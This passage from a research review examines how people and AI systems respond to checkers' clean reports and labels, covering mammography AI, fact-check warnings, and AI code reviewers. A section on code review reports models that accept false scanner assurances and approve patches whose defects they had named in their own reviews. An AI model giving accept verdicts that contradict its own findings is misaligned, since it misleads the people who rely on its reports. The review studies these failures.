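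The best evidence on how radiologists treat low-risk ratings in daily work comes from Germany. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI tagged 57% of the examinations as "normal", in effect a clean report. It displayed an alert if a radiologist was about to clear an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The researchers also ran the AI on examinations that both radiologists had read without it, to see which would have been tagged "normal".

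| Examinations tagged "normal" | At least one radiologist used the AI | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for group discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the rate in the right-hand column, radiologists using the AI would have found about 36 cancers in these examinations instead of 20. The tag may have caused them to miss the other 16. But they sent slightly more of these women for discussion and recalled slightly more of them, so they had not simply stopped raising suspicions. The difference is also close to what chance could produce with so few cancers.

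The two groups were not strictly comparable either. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI, and it tagged 59% of the cases they read with it as "normal", compared with 53% of the others. They may have preferred to use it for cases that looked straightforward, which would leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group. In more than half of that group's cases, only one of the two radiologists used the AI, so the other did not see the tag.

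Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The researchers could not measure times without the AI, so they could not tell whether the tag made radiologists hurry or whether the tagged mammograms were easier to read.

Reading the tagged examinations faster may well have been sensible. At an average of 39 seconds per examination, a radiologist would have spent about 84 hours on tagged examinations for every cancer found among them, compared with a little over one hour for the remaining examinations, which averaged 67 seconds each. This difference is the argument for "normative reliance" in a real screening programme.

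Any loss was also small compared with the overall gain. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. Across the 260,739 women in the AI group, that is about 260 additional cancers, while the tag may have led radiologists to miss 16.

These figures count only the cancers that radiologists found. A woman with cancer would appear in the table as healthy if her scan was tagged "normal" and both readers saw nothing. Such cancers are found later, often as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covered women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, the AI gave a low score to eight of 18 interval cancers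 and marked the wrong part of the breast in seven others. Few of these 15 reports would have helped a radiologist who had overlooked the cancer.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, counted interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that women in the AI group with low or intermediate risk scores had one human reader instead of the usual two. If low scores had led radiologists to miss many cancers, interval cancers should have been more common in this group, especially without a second reader. Sánchez instead gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and cleared the same share of healthy women.

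MASAI is strong evidence that AI-supported screening as a whole did not miss more cancers. It cannot rule out that low scores led radiologists to miss some cancers, because the additional ones they found with the AI's help could have outnumbered those they missed. To measure the effect of low scores separately, a trial would have to show them to some radiologists, hide them from others at random, and follow the women until their next screening.

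## What people infer about claims that carry no warning

In most experiments on checkers, researchers count missed errors or ask people how sure they are of their own decisions. Misinformation researchers ask more directly how accurate a particular claim seems. In December 2016 Facebook began tagging stories that fact-checkers had debunked, but most false stories never got a tag. Psychologists wondered whether the tags made people more likely to believe the untagged false stories, an increase in belief they call the implied truth effect.

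### Headlines with and without warnings

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant saw 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, 12 true and 12 fabricated. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the fabricated headlines. Participants rated the accuracy of every headline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate).

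| Headlines | Rating when no headline had a warning | Rating when some did |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning in the second group | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| False, without a warning in either group | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a warning in either group | 0.530 | 0.542 |

A warning lowered the rating of a false headline by 0.033. The ratings of false headlines without a warning rose by 0.009, just over a quarter as much. With true headlines included, the rise was about a third the size of the drop. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the warning or did not understand it.

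A small rise in belief in unflagged false headlines can outweigh a larger drop for flagged ones if many more headlines go unflagged. By these averages, warnings would increase total belief in false headlines if fact-checkers flagged fewer than about one in five of them. Pennycook and colleagues put the limit at one in three. Both figures may be too high, because participants saw warnings on half of the false headlines. People who rarely see warnings have less reason to think that anyone has checked the headlines without them.

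### Why a missing warning counts as evidence

Suppose 60 of 100 headlines are true and 40 are false. Fact-checkers pick half of them at random, make no mistakes and flag the 20 false ones they find. The other 80 carry no warning, and readers can't tell which of them were checked. But 60 of the 80 are true, so the chance that an unflagged headline is true has risen from 60% to 75%. If the fact-checkers had checked only five headlines and flagged two, it would have risen to just 61%.

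The calculation for a claim with no warning is the same as for a clean report, except that sensitivity now depends mainly on how much the fact-checkers check. In a formal model by Pennycook and colleagues, a person who follows Bayes' rule always becomes more confident in unflagged headlines, whatever they believed at first and however many headlines they think fact-checkers have examined.

The implied truth effect is therefore not necessarily a bias. In the experiment, half of the false headlines had warnings and none of the true ones did, so the absence of a warning should have doubled the odds that a headline was true. Someone who gave a headline a 20% chance of being true should have raised that to 33%. The ratings were not probabilities, and nobody had told participants what share of the false headlines would have warnings. Even so, the average rise of about 0.01 looks more like too little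 updating than too much. The harm is that false headlines without warnings gain credibility along with the true ones.

Only some participants seem to have made this inference. When the researchers asked part of the warning group about the unflagged headlines, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them, and about half said nobody had checked them yet. The small average change may therefore reflect a larger change among a minority of readers.

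### Labels that mark headlines as verified

If the problem is that a missing warning has two possible meanings, a second label should solve it. Suppose the fact-checkers in the example also mark the 30 true headlines they find as "TRUE". That leaves 50 headlines without a label, 30 of them true. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true is back to its original 60%, because a missing label now means only that nobody has checked the headline.

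The result depends on fact-checkers choosing headlines at random. If they mostly check suspicious ones, the headlines they don't check are still somewhat more likely to be true.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the second label on 1,568 people who used social media and were willing to share political content there. Each saw 32 headlines. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. This time the researchers asked participants whether they would consider sharing each headline.

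| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labelled "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" labels were used, people became more willing to share unlabelled false headlines. This increase was nearly half as large as the decrease for labelled headlines. Adding "TRUE" labels removed the increase and left people slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than if there had been no labels at all. The drawback is that people also became less willing to share unlabelled true headlines.

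The participants' explanations fit the theory. In the group with only "FALSE" labels, 38.3% thought that unlabelled headlines had passed a check. Adding "TRUE" labels reduced this to 16.0%. The instructions had told the group with both labels that unlabelled headlines were unchecked, so about one person in six in that group had misread, forgotten or disbelieved the instructions.

This second study measured sharing, not belief. People also share headlines for other reasons, such as to impress friends or show which side they are on, and a headline without a "TRUE" label may seem embarrassing to share when others have one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that "TRUE" labels stop the rise in sharing, but only indirect evidence that they stop the rise in belief.

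The nearest a checking tool could come to a fact-checker's "TRUE" label would be to mark which parts of the work it had inspected. These marks would reveal files that a code scanner had skipped, but they would be a much weaker assurance than "TRUE", since a spelling checker would mark "form" as inspected even where the writer meant "from".

### An experiment that found no clear effect

There is good evidence that warnings reduce belief in the claims they label. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Their effect on unlabelled claims is less certain.

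Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested whether tagging some false headlines makes people believe untagged ones more, and found no statistically significant effect. They ran their experiment in May 2017, two months before Pennycook and colleagues began theirs, so it was an independent test rather than an attempted replication. Their 2,994 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, included a control group that saw no headlines. The others rated six false headlines and three true ones on a scale from 1 to 4. In some groups, four of the false headlines were tagged either "Disputed" or "Rated false".

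Ratings of the two untagged false headlines were 0.02 points higher when the others were tagged "Disputed" and 0.04 points higher when they were tagged "Rated false". The effect Pennycook and colleagues found comes to about 0.03 points on the same scale. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was not precise enough to detect an effect of that size. Their margins of error run from −0.07 to 0.11 for "Disputed" and from −0.05 to 0.16 for "Rated false".

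The result raises doubt about whether belief in untagged headlines rises in proportion to the fall in belief in tagged ones. The tags lowered belief by 0.24 and 0.34 points, much more than the drop of about 0.10 in the other experiment. If the rise were always a third of the fall, it should have been 0.08 and 0.11 points. The estimates are well below that, though their margins of error include both figures.

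Clayton and colleagues also gave some participants a general warning about misleading articles before they saw any headlines. The warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12, so it made people more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. People who read the warning and then saw "Rated false" tags did not lose belief in the true headlines. The published estimates imply that they rated those headlines about 0.17 points higher than people who read the warning but saw no tags. This is consistent with an implied truth effect, but it is one result among many comparisons, and the difference for untagged false headlines was much smaller.

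### Labels on AI-generated images

An "AI-generated" label indicates how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true, so the absence of a label should not make a claim more believable. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether it does. They showed social media posts with images to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether each claim was true. True and false claims each appeared with both AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong or missing.

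When labels were in use, people more often believed false claims with human-made images. The published model implies their odds of rejecting such a claim fell by roughly 15%, while their odds of rejecting a false claim with an AI-generated image rose by about 25%. They also became more doubtful of true claims with AI-generated images. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

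This result supports the implied truth effect for false claims, with a different kind of label. But belief in true claims with human-made images did not change, whereas Pennycook and colleagues had found that belief rose by similar amounts for true and false headlines.

The labels did not affect how confident people were in their answers. A confidence rating could stay the same while the judgement changed, as with the radiologists who saw a false "Normal".

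One proposal is to label human-made images as well. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 30 people looked at faces with and without labels. An early brain response was stronger when a face had a label, whether the label identified it as human or AI-generated. People also looked at more places on labelled faces, but did not spend longer looking at them overall. The study did not measure trust, and it does not show whether a "human-made" label would change what people think of unlabelled images.

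### Highlighted fallacies and chatbot confidence

Some newer tools mark doubtful passages within a text. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension that uses a language model to highlight faulty reasoning in online comments. One of the 18 users in its study worried that readers might think "just the highlight is the iffy part and everything else is accurate". Programmers had described much the same reaction to unhighlighted code.

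The fear is reasonable, because the extension checked for only five common fallacies and identified them with an average accuracy of 84%. Another participant noticed unsupported statements that the extension had not highlighted. A well-argued comment can also be factually wrong without containing a fallacy to mark.

However, Lim and colleagues recorded this only as a concern. They did not ask participants how accurate the unhighlighted text seemed, or compare their answers with those of people who read the same text without highlights. They suggest hiding the highlights until people have read the comments, but they have not tested this, and they point out that people may be reluctant to revise a first impression.

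*When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026 by Warren, Eser and colleagues, examined chatbot factuality indicators, such as confidence labels or lists of sources, which help users judge whether an answer is true. In an experiment, 5,151 American AI users each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were correct and some were wrong, and each had one of five types of indicator or none.

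Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those shown low confidence. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by almost exactly the same amount (3.77 compared with 3.62). The researchers had assigned the confidence labels regardless of whether the answers were correct, so the labels influenced people about as much as correctness did, although neither effect was large. The type of indicator made no difference to trust once participants learned whether the answer was right.

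The experiment by Warren and colleagues measured belief in each answer as a whole, and each person saw only one answer. People whose answer had no indicator did not know that other answers had one, so they could not infer anything from its absence. The experiment therefore did not test the implied truth effect.

In their interviews with eight users, one took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Others thought the percentage showed how likely the answer was to be right, how much of it was accurate or how closely it followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who thinks the checking is finished has less reason to search for errors than someone who sees a 15% chance of error, but the researchers did not measure whether people with different interpretations checked answers differently.

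Another user suggested highlighting the less certain parts of an answer and asking readers to fact-check those. The highlights would show people where to start, but leave the rest of the answer unmarked. An experiment could test how readers judge the unmarked text by planting an error in it and asking people to rate that sentence with and without highlights elsewhere.

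## How AI models treat a checker's assurances

Some software teams now give the output of code scanners to a language model, which judges whether the code is safe. Others have a model review the code and write its own report. If the model accepts a false reassurance, anyone who relies on its verdict will make the same mistake.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond when some of a scanner's notes are false. They used 916 pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from a public collection of security flaws in C and C++ code. Each pair contained a function with a known vulnerability and the repaired version of that function. The models had to call each function vulnerable or safe. The study covered 16,572 of these audits by eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as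 whether it reasons at length before answering.

### True and false notes about the same operations

The researchers wrote a program that makes notes on risky operations, such as looking up a list item by its position. An assurance is a note that the function checks the position first, and a concern is a note that it doesn't.

In each audit, the model saw no notes, true notes or false notes. The false notes on vulnerable functions were assurances that the missing check existed. The false notes on repaired functions were alarms that the check the repair had added was missing. A model could tell that either kind was false by reading the function.

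Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function. The code and the task also stayed the same, so a difference in verdicts must come from the notes being false. Comparing false notes with no notes would have mixed the effect of falsehood with the effect of drawing a model's attention to an operation, which any note does.

| Configuration | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes | With false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes | With false alarms |
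|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had detected with true notes, and detected only one that it had missed with true notes. Deepseek-v4-pro also detected fewer vulnerable functions with false assurances, but that drop could be due to chance because it is based on only 29 functions.

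False alarms did not cause the same harm. Two of the models cleared significantly more repaired functions with a false alarm than with true notes. When told that a check was missing, the models typically went to the cited operation, found the check and called the alarm a false positive, but when told that a check existed, they more often repeated the assurance as fact and moved on. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

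The 11-point drop for deepseek-chat reflects the loss of a correct warning as well as false reassurance, because on a vulnerable function the false assurances replace true notes that identify the missing check. True notes about the relevant operations had raised this model's detection by about 6 points compared with no notes. The false assurances may therefore have lowered detection by only about 5 points relative to having no scanner, although the 6-point gain could itself be due to chance.

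### The replication on seven new models

Accuracy can hide how much a model follows the notes. With true notes, qwen-plus called 77% of functions vulnerable, so false alarms could hardly raise that share. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far false notes, compared with true ones, shifted verdicts towards what was written in the notes. They subtracted the shift caused by false alarms from the shift caused by false assurances, so a positive result means that the assurances shifted verdicts more.

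They devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations' results, so they wrote down their prediction and analysis plan before testing seven new models. False assurances moved the new models' verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", on average. False alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable", rather than towards it. The average difference was 16 points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 24, and it was positive for six of the seven models.

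Four of the seven detected significantly fewer vulnerable functions when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On a later set of 300 pairs, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's score by 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. They lowered qwen-plus's score by 11 points, although they had barely affected that model before. The study also included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

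### Getting a model to check the assurances

To test whether the models accepted false assurances because they could not refute them, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check every claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could find most of the errors but had not looked for them.

Assurances were still somewhat harder to refute completely than alarms. In 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm about 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance about only 36 of the vulnerable ones. It could refute an alarm by finding one check, whereas refuting an assurance, like refuting a clean report, required establishing that no such check existed.

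Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Rewording each assurance as something "to verify" was the most promising change, and it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. But Liu and Gao had chosen it as the best of four methods on those same functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not help either, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Deleting all the assurances did not protect against the effect of the false ones, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

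Moving the check into a separate step worked better. The model first marked each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In a second request, it audited the function with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. On the 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower it when the assurances were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could be due to chance.

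In earlier trials, hiding the refuted claims helped only about half as much as showing them. An explicit correction seems to help more than just removing the false claim.

These notes gave stronger assurance than a clean report, because each one claimed that a particular check existed. *Fixed or Deleted?* comes closer to testing a clean report. Three Claude models worked on five correct code changes. When a commercial checker reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. When they reviewed the same changes without the checker, they edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. But the models with the checker had been told only to fix its findings, so they may have left the code alone because they were following instructions, not because they trusted the report. The clean reports were also correct, and they prevented needless edits. The study's author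 works for the company that makes the checker.

### How often AI reviewers miss known bugs

People also rely on reports from AI reviewers, and the errors these reviewers miss matter more because human reviewers tend to check the places an automated review flags. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers did not know there was a bug to find.

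The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change went into the program, and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. On private code from one large company, detection rates were up to 25.5 percentage points lower, partly because finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project.

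Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. Most misses therefore happened after the model had opened the right file. In one case, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do. Every model accepted the programmer's account instead of testing it, and so approved a faulty condition.

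*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, from November, reports a much lower detection rate. The best of nine systems detected about a third of 174 known defects. The two rates are not comparable, because these systems used older models, including GPT-5.2, and the defects came from different projects. Google's Gemini Code Assist detected only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. Someone who judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate the share of defects it detects.

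Both benchmarks count one known bug per change, so a reviewer gets no credit for finding a different one. A review that misses the known bug may still flag other problems, so a miss is not always a clean report. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, which means many of the bugs it missed were in unmarked parts of code it had criticised elsewhere.

### Naming a defect and accepting the code

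A study of accept-or-reject verdicts is closer to the clean-report case. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but stricter tests and a closer reading showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run the code but did not see the results of either set of tests. Each model worked at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much it does before answering.

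| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

About one in six Django patches that pass the standard tests is wrong. By Bayes' rule, acceptance by Opus at high effort lowers the chance that such a patch is wrong from 17% to 9%. Acceptance by Haiku at low effort lowers it only to 14%.

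At low effort, Opus recorded no reasoning for 18 of the 70 patches it accepted, and every review without recorded reasoning ended in acceptance.

Reviewers sometimes accepted a patch even after finding the defect. Across all models and effort levels, reviewers named the defect in 257 of 495 reviews of wrong patches, but accepted the patch in 111 of those 257 (43%). A person who read only the verdict in those 111 reviews would have missed the warning in the text.

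Many of these acceptances may be defensible, because the reviewers were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers, later judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The requirement was clear for only six. At high effort, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one of these six, and Haiku accepted two. Six patches are too few for a reliable error rate, but the results suggest that 45% is too high an estimate of how often Opus approves code that fails to do what someone asked for.

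A checker can also comment on a defect without the comment affecting the verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked conversations with agents handling customer transactions. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 rounds, but none of the notes changed the outcome. The scoring form had no category for many of the bugs, and the final pass-or-fail decision did not use the notes.

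In other work, models often fail to notice the defect at all. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) reports that five models fixed 91% of defects when told about them, but avoided only about 20% of the same defects when they had to foresee them while writing the original code.

### How far the likeness to human automation bias goes

Liu and Gao compare their models to people with automation bias. In their account, an alarm prompts a search for the missing check, while an assurance gives a reason to stop looking. The models' answers fit this account, but the study did not test it directly. Liu and Gao note that training models to agree with users might have the same effect.

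Some explanations of automation bias in people do not easily apply to AI models. In Manzey and colleagues' account, people check less as they repeatedly see an aid proved right. Liu and Gao's models judged each function separately, so they had no history of correct notes from the scanner to make them complacent. They also had no second task competing for their attention, unlike Skitka's students.

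Models can also use an answer they have already judged to be wrong, a failure that seems to be rare in people. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers to problems in logic, arithmetic and science. On some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to judge it still used it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. By contrast, only one of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the space-capsule experiment knew that the readings contradicted it.

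The models did the judging and the solving in separate trials, so a model may not have made the check while solving. But Kawada and Kellis also found that they could detect the result of a check in Llama's internal activity, and that altering it left the answer almost unchanged, whereas in Gemma altering it changed the answer. The cause may therefore differ even between two models that behave alike.

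They also found that the same evidence could help weaker models and harm stronger ones. The mammography software similarly helped weaker readers and harmed stronger ones. Models and people need not share a psychology to show this pattern, because any model or person that does well unaided has more accuracy to lose.

It is also unclear whether models defer to tools in particular. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes trials in which Claude Opus 5 was asked to look up made-up codes and was given wrong ones. The model repeated the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when a tool returned it, and in all 60 when it appeared as ordinary text that the instructions had announced in advance. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool every time and never gave a wrong code. The study tested one model on one artificial task, but it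 suggests that a model may accept a scanner's assurance simply because the assurance is in the prompt.

Models' apparent attitudes to automation also change quickly. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that models in 2024 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the same models saw the track records of an expert and an algorithm and had to bet on one of them, they tended to choose the algorithm, even when it had done worse. By January 2026, newer models rated the two as about equally trustworthy and bet more accurately. Bo and colleagues caution against reading such results as evidence that models hold preferences as people do. A team that relies on a model to read a checker's output would need to test that model with false assurances, and repeat the test when it changes models.

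## Experiments that changed what the checker reports

Liu and Gao tried several ways to make AI models trust a scanner's assurances less. Researchers have tried similar changes on people, such as warning them about the checker's mistakes, delaying its marks or explaining its advice. Most of these changes affect how people treat the checker's findings, so they can reduce the total number of errors without reducing errors in work that gets a clean report.

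### Warnings that the checker can be wrong

In 2023, researchers at the University of Warwick tested whether a warning makes people rely less on computer marks. The participants had no medical training, so the researchers taught them to recognise a few masses and pasted those masses into normal mammograms. A red box correctly marked 60% of the masses. Another 20% had a box only in the wrong place, and the last 20% had no box, which made them false clean reports. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

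In the first experiment, 20 people read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and 20 others read that a wrong box was likely to make them miss a cancer. The two groups did not differ significantly in misses or false alarms.

The second experiment used stronger messages and 40 new participants. One group read that the boxes had been accurate and that participants should use them. The other group read that the boxes were often wrong, that people who rely on them fail to search properly, and that participants should ignore them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a box marked healthy tissue. It didn't miss more of the correctly marked cancers, but the warning had no detectable effect on how often participants missed cancers without a box.

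Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When the researchers reduced the share to one in ten, the strong warning still cut false alarms but no longer significantly affected misses of any kind.

These comparisons probably overstate the effect of a warning. Every group read a message, and the unwarned group's message told them to use the boxes, so some of the gap may come from that encouragement. The warned group also spent no longer on each image (1.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.7), so they seem to have trusted the boxes less without searching harder.

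The spreadsheet warning, by contrast, led people to find more of the unmarked faults but also to raise more false alarms. The wording may explain the difference. The mammogram warning was mainly against trusting findings, so people dismissed more of them. The spreadsheet warning was that the tool does not highlight every fault, so people examined the uncoloured cells and reported more of them as faulty, rightly or wrongly. Only the second kind of warning is relevant to a clean report, and it is likely to bring more false alarms.

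### Searching before the marks appear

A designer can withhold the marks until people have finished searching, instead of telling them to resist the marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes two experiments from 2022 that tested this, again with untrained participants and simulated cancers. In the second, 20 people judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions. In one session, any box appeared with the image. In the other, people gave an answer, then saw the image again with any box and gave a final answer. One image in ten contained a cancer.

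People missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared immediately and 21% when they searched first. False alarms did not change significantly. The improvement came from images with a box in the wrong place. For cancers without a box, the order made no significant difference, although 20 such images per session were too few to rule out a modest effect.

Searching first also raised misses of correctly marked cancers from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people who had already answered "absent" were reluctant to change their minds. This drawback matters more as a checker improves. Judging from the published averages, if the miss rate for each kind of image stayed the same, the benefit of searching first would disappear once the software marked around 80% of the cancers correctly, instead of 60%.

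Even the improvement on images with a misplaced box is uncertain, because participants reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who had found nothing could see a box on healthy tissue, change the answer to "present" and get credit for finding the cancer. Final answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for first answers, so people were not searching the image again. The paper suggests that they trusted the box to mark something they had missed. But if that were the whole explanation, false alarms on healthy images with a box should also have risen, and they did not rise significantly.

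People may also search less carefully the first time if they expect help afterwards. *The optimal use of computer aided detection* cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of an image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming. A clean report has no marks to make up for that reduced search.

In the other 2022 experiment, people could choose whether to see the software's marks after answering. They chose to see them on only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when the image contained a cancer (40%) than when it did not (35%). Compared with marks that appeared at once, optional marks increased misses from 26% to 32% but reduced false alarms from 30% to 17%.

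Some of these participants may not have been trying very hard, since the analysis excluded one response in seven, nearly always because it was impossibly fast. An earlier study that awarded points for good performance found more benefit from optional marks, so people with more at stake might use the marks more often.

### Whether findings make people search the rest

When a checker finds a genuine defect, people have good reason to suspect the rest of the work. Suppose every spreadsheet has two parts. Half of the spreadsheets are easy, with a 10% chance of a defect in each part, and half are hard, with a 50% chance in each part. The checker inspects only one part, where it catches 60% of defects and never raises a false alarm. Before the check, the other part has a 30% chance of a defect. If the checker finds a defect, that chance rises to 43%, because the spreadsheet is probably hard. If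 it finds nothing, the chance falls to 27%.

People do not always draw this conclusion. In the spreadsheet and code review experiments, genuine findings seem to have drawn attention away from the unmarked parts.

Other results suggest that a checker's findings can help, as boxes on "Abnormal" X-rays may have done. In both 2022 experiments and the earlier mammogram study, people missed fewer cancers when the marks were in the wrong place than when there were none. But in the first 2023 experiment, misses were most common when the boxes were misplaced.

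The frequency of cancer may explain the reversal. In the 2022 experiments, an image had a 26% chance of containing a cancer if it had a box and a 3% chance if it did not. In the 2023 experiment, where half of the images contained a mass, the chances were 76% and 21%. People in the 2022 experiments therefore had little reason to keep searching an image without a box. Such images were still worth searching carefully in the 2023 experiment, where a misplaced box may have been mainly a distraction. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments differed in other ways.

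None of the misplaced boxes marked a real defect, so these experiments cannot show what people do after learning that the work is faulty. A better experiment would keep the missed defect the same and vary whether the checker reported a real defect, a false alarm or nothing elsewhere in the work. Participants would have to say where each defect was.

If only genuine findings helped people find other defects, people would probably be inferring from them that the work was unreliable. If findings helped more when people could check them quickly, the benefit would probably come from having more attention left for the search. If people missed more defects farther from a finding, the findings would be drawing attention away from the rest of the work.

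### Explanations and forced decisions

An explanation can make a wrong finding more persuasive, even though it is meant to help people recognise the error. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, review evidence that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of evaluating its content. In some studies, simply including explanations increased overreliance. Incomplete explanations of AI-written assertions raised programmers' confidence but not their accuracy.

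*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which people check advice when checking is easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, if a tool notes that a formula stops one row short, the user can confirm it with a glance at the spreadsheet. A page of reasoning about why a forecast is plausible may take longer to check than the forecast itself.

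Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people, who saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI, which was wrong about a quarter of the meals, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

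| Meals for which the AI was wrong | Identified the right ingredient to replace | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forced to choose, wait or click first | 27% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people had lost, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Everyone who had the AI also saw its explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm the explanations caused.

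Forcing brought no overall gain in accuracy. Across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They also found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that relied on user ratings might choose the design that protects people least from the AI's mistakes. When the researchers counted answers as correct only if people also picked the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only those who said they enjoyed demanding mental work.

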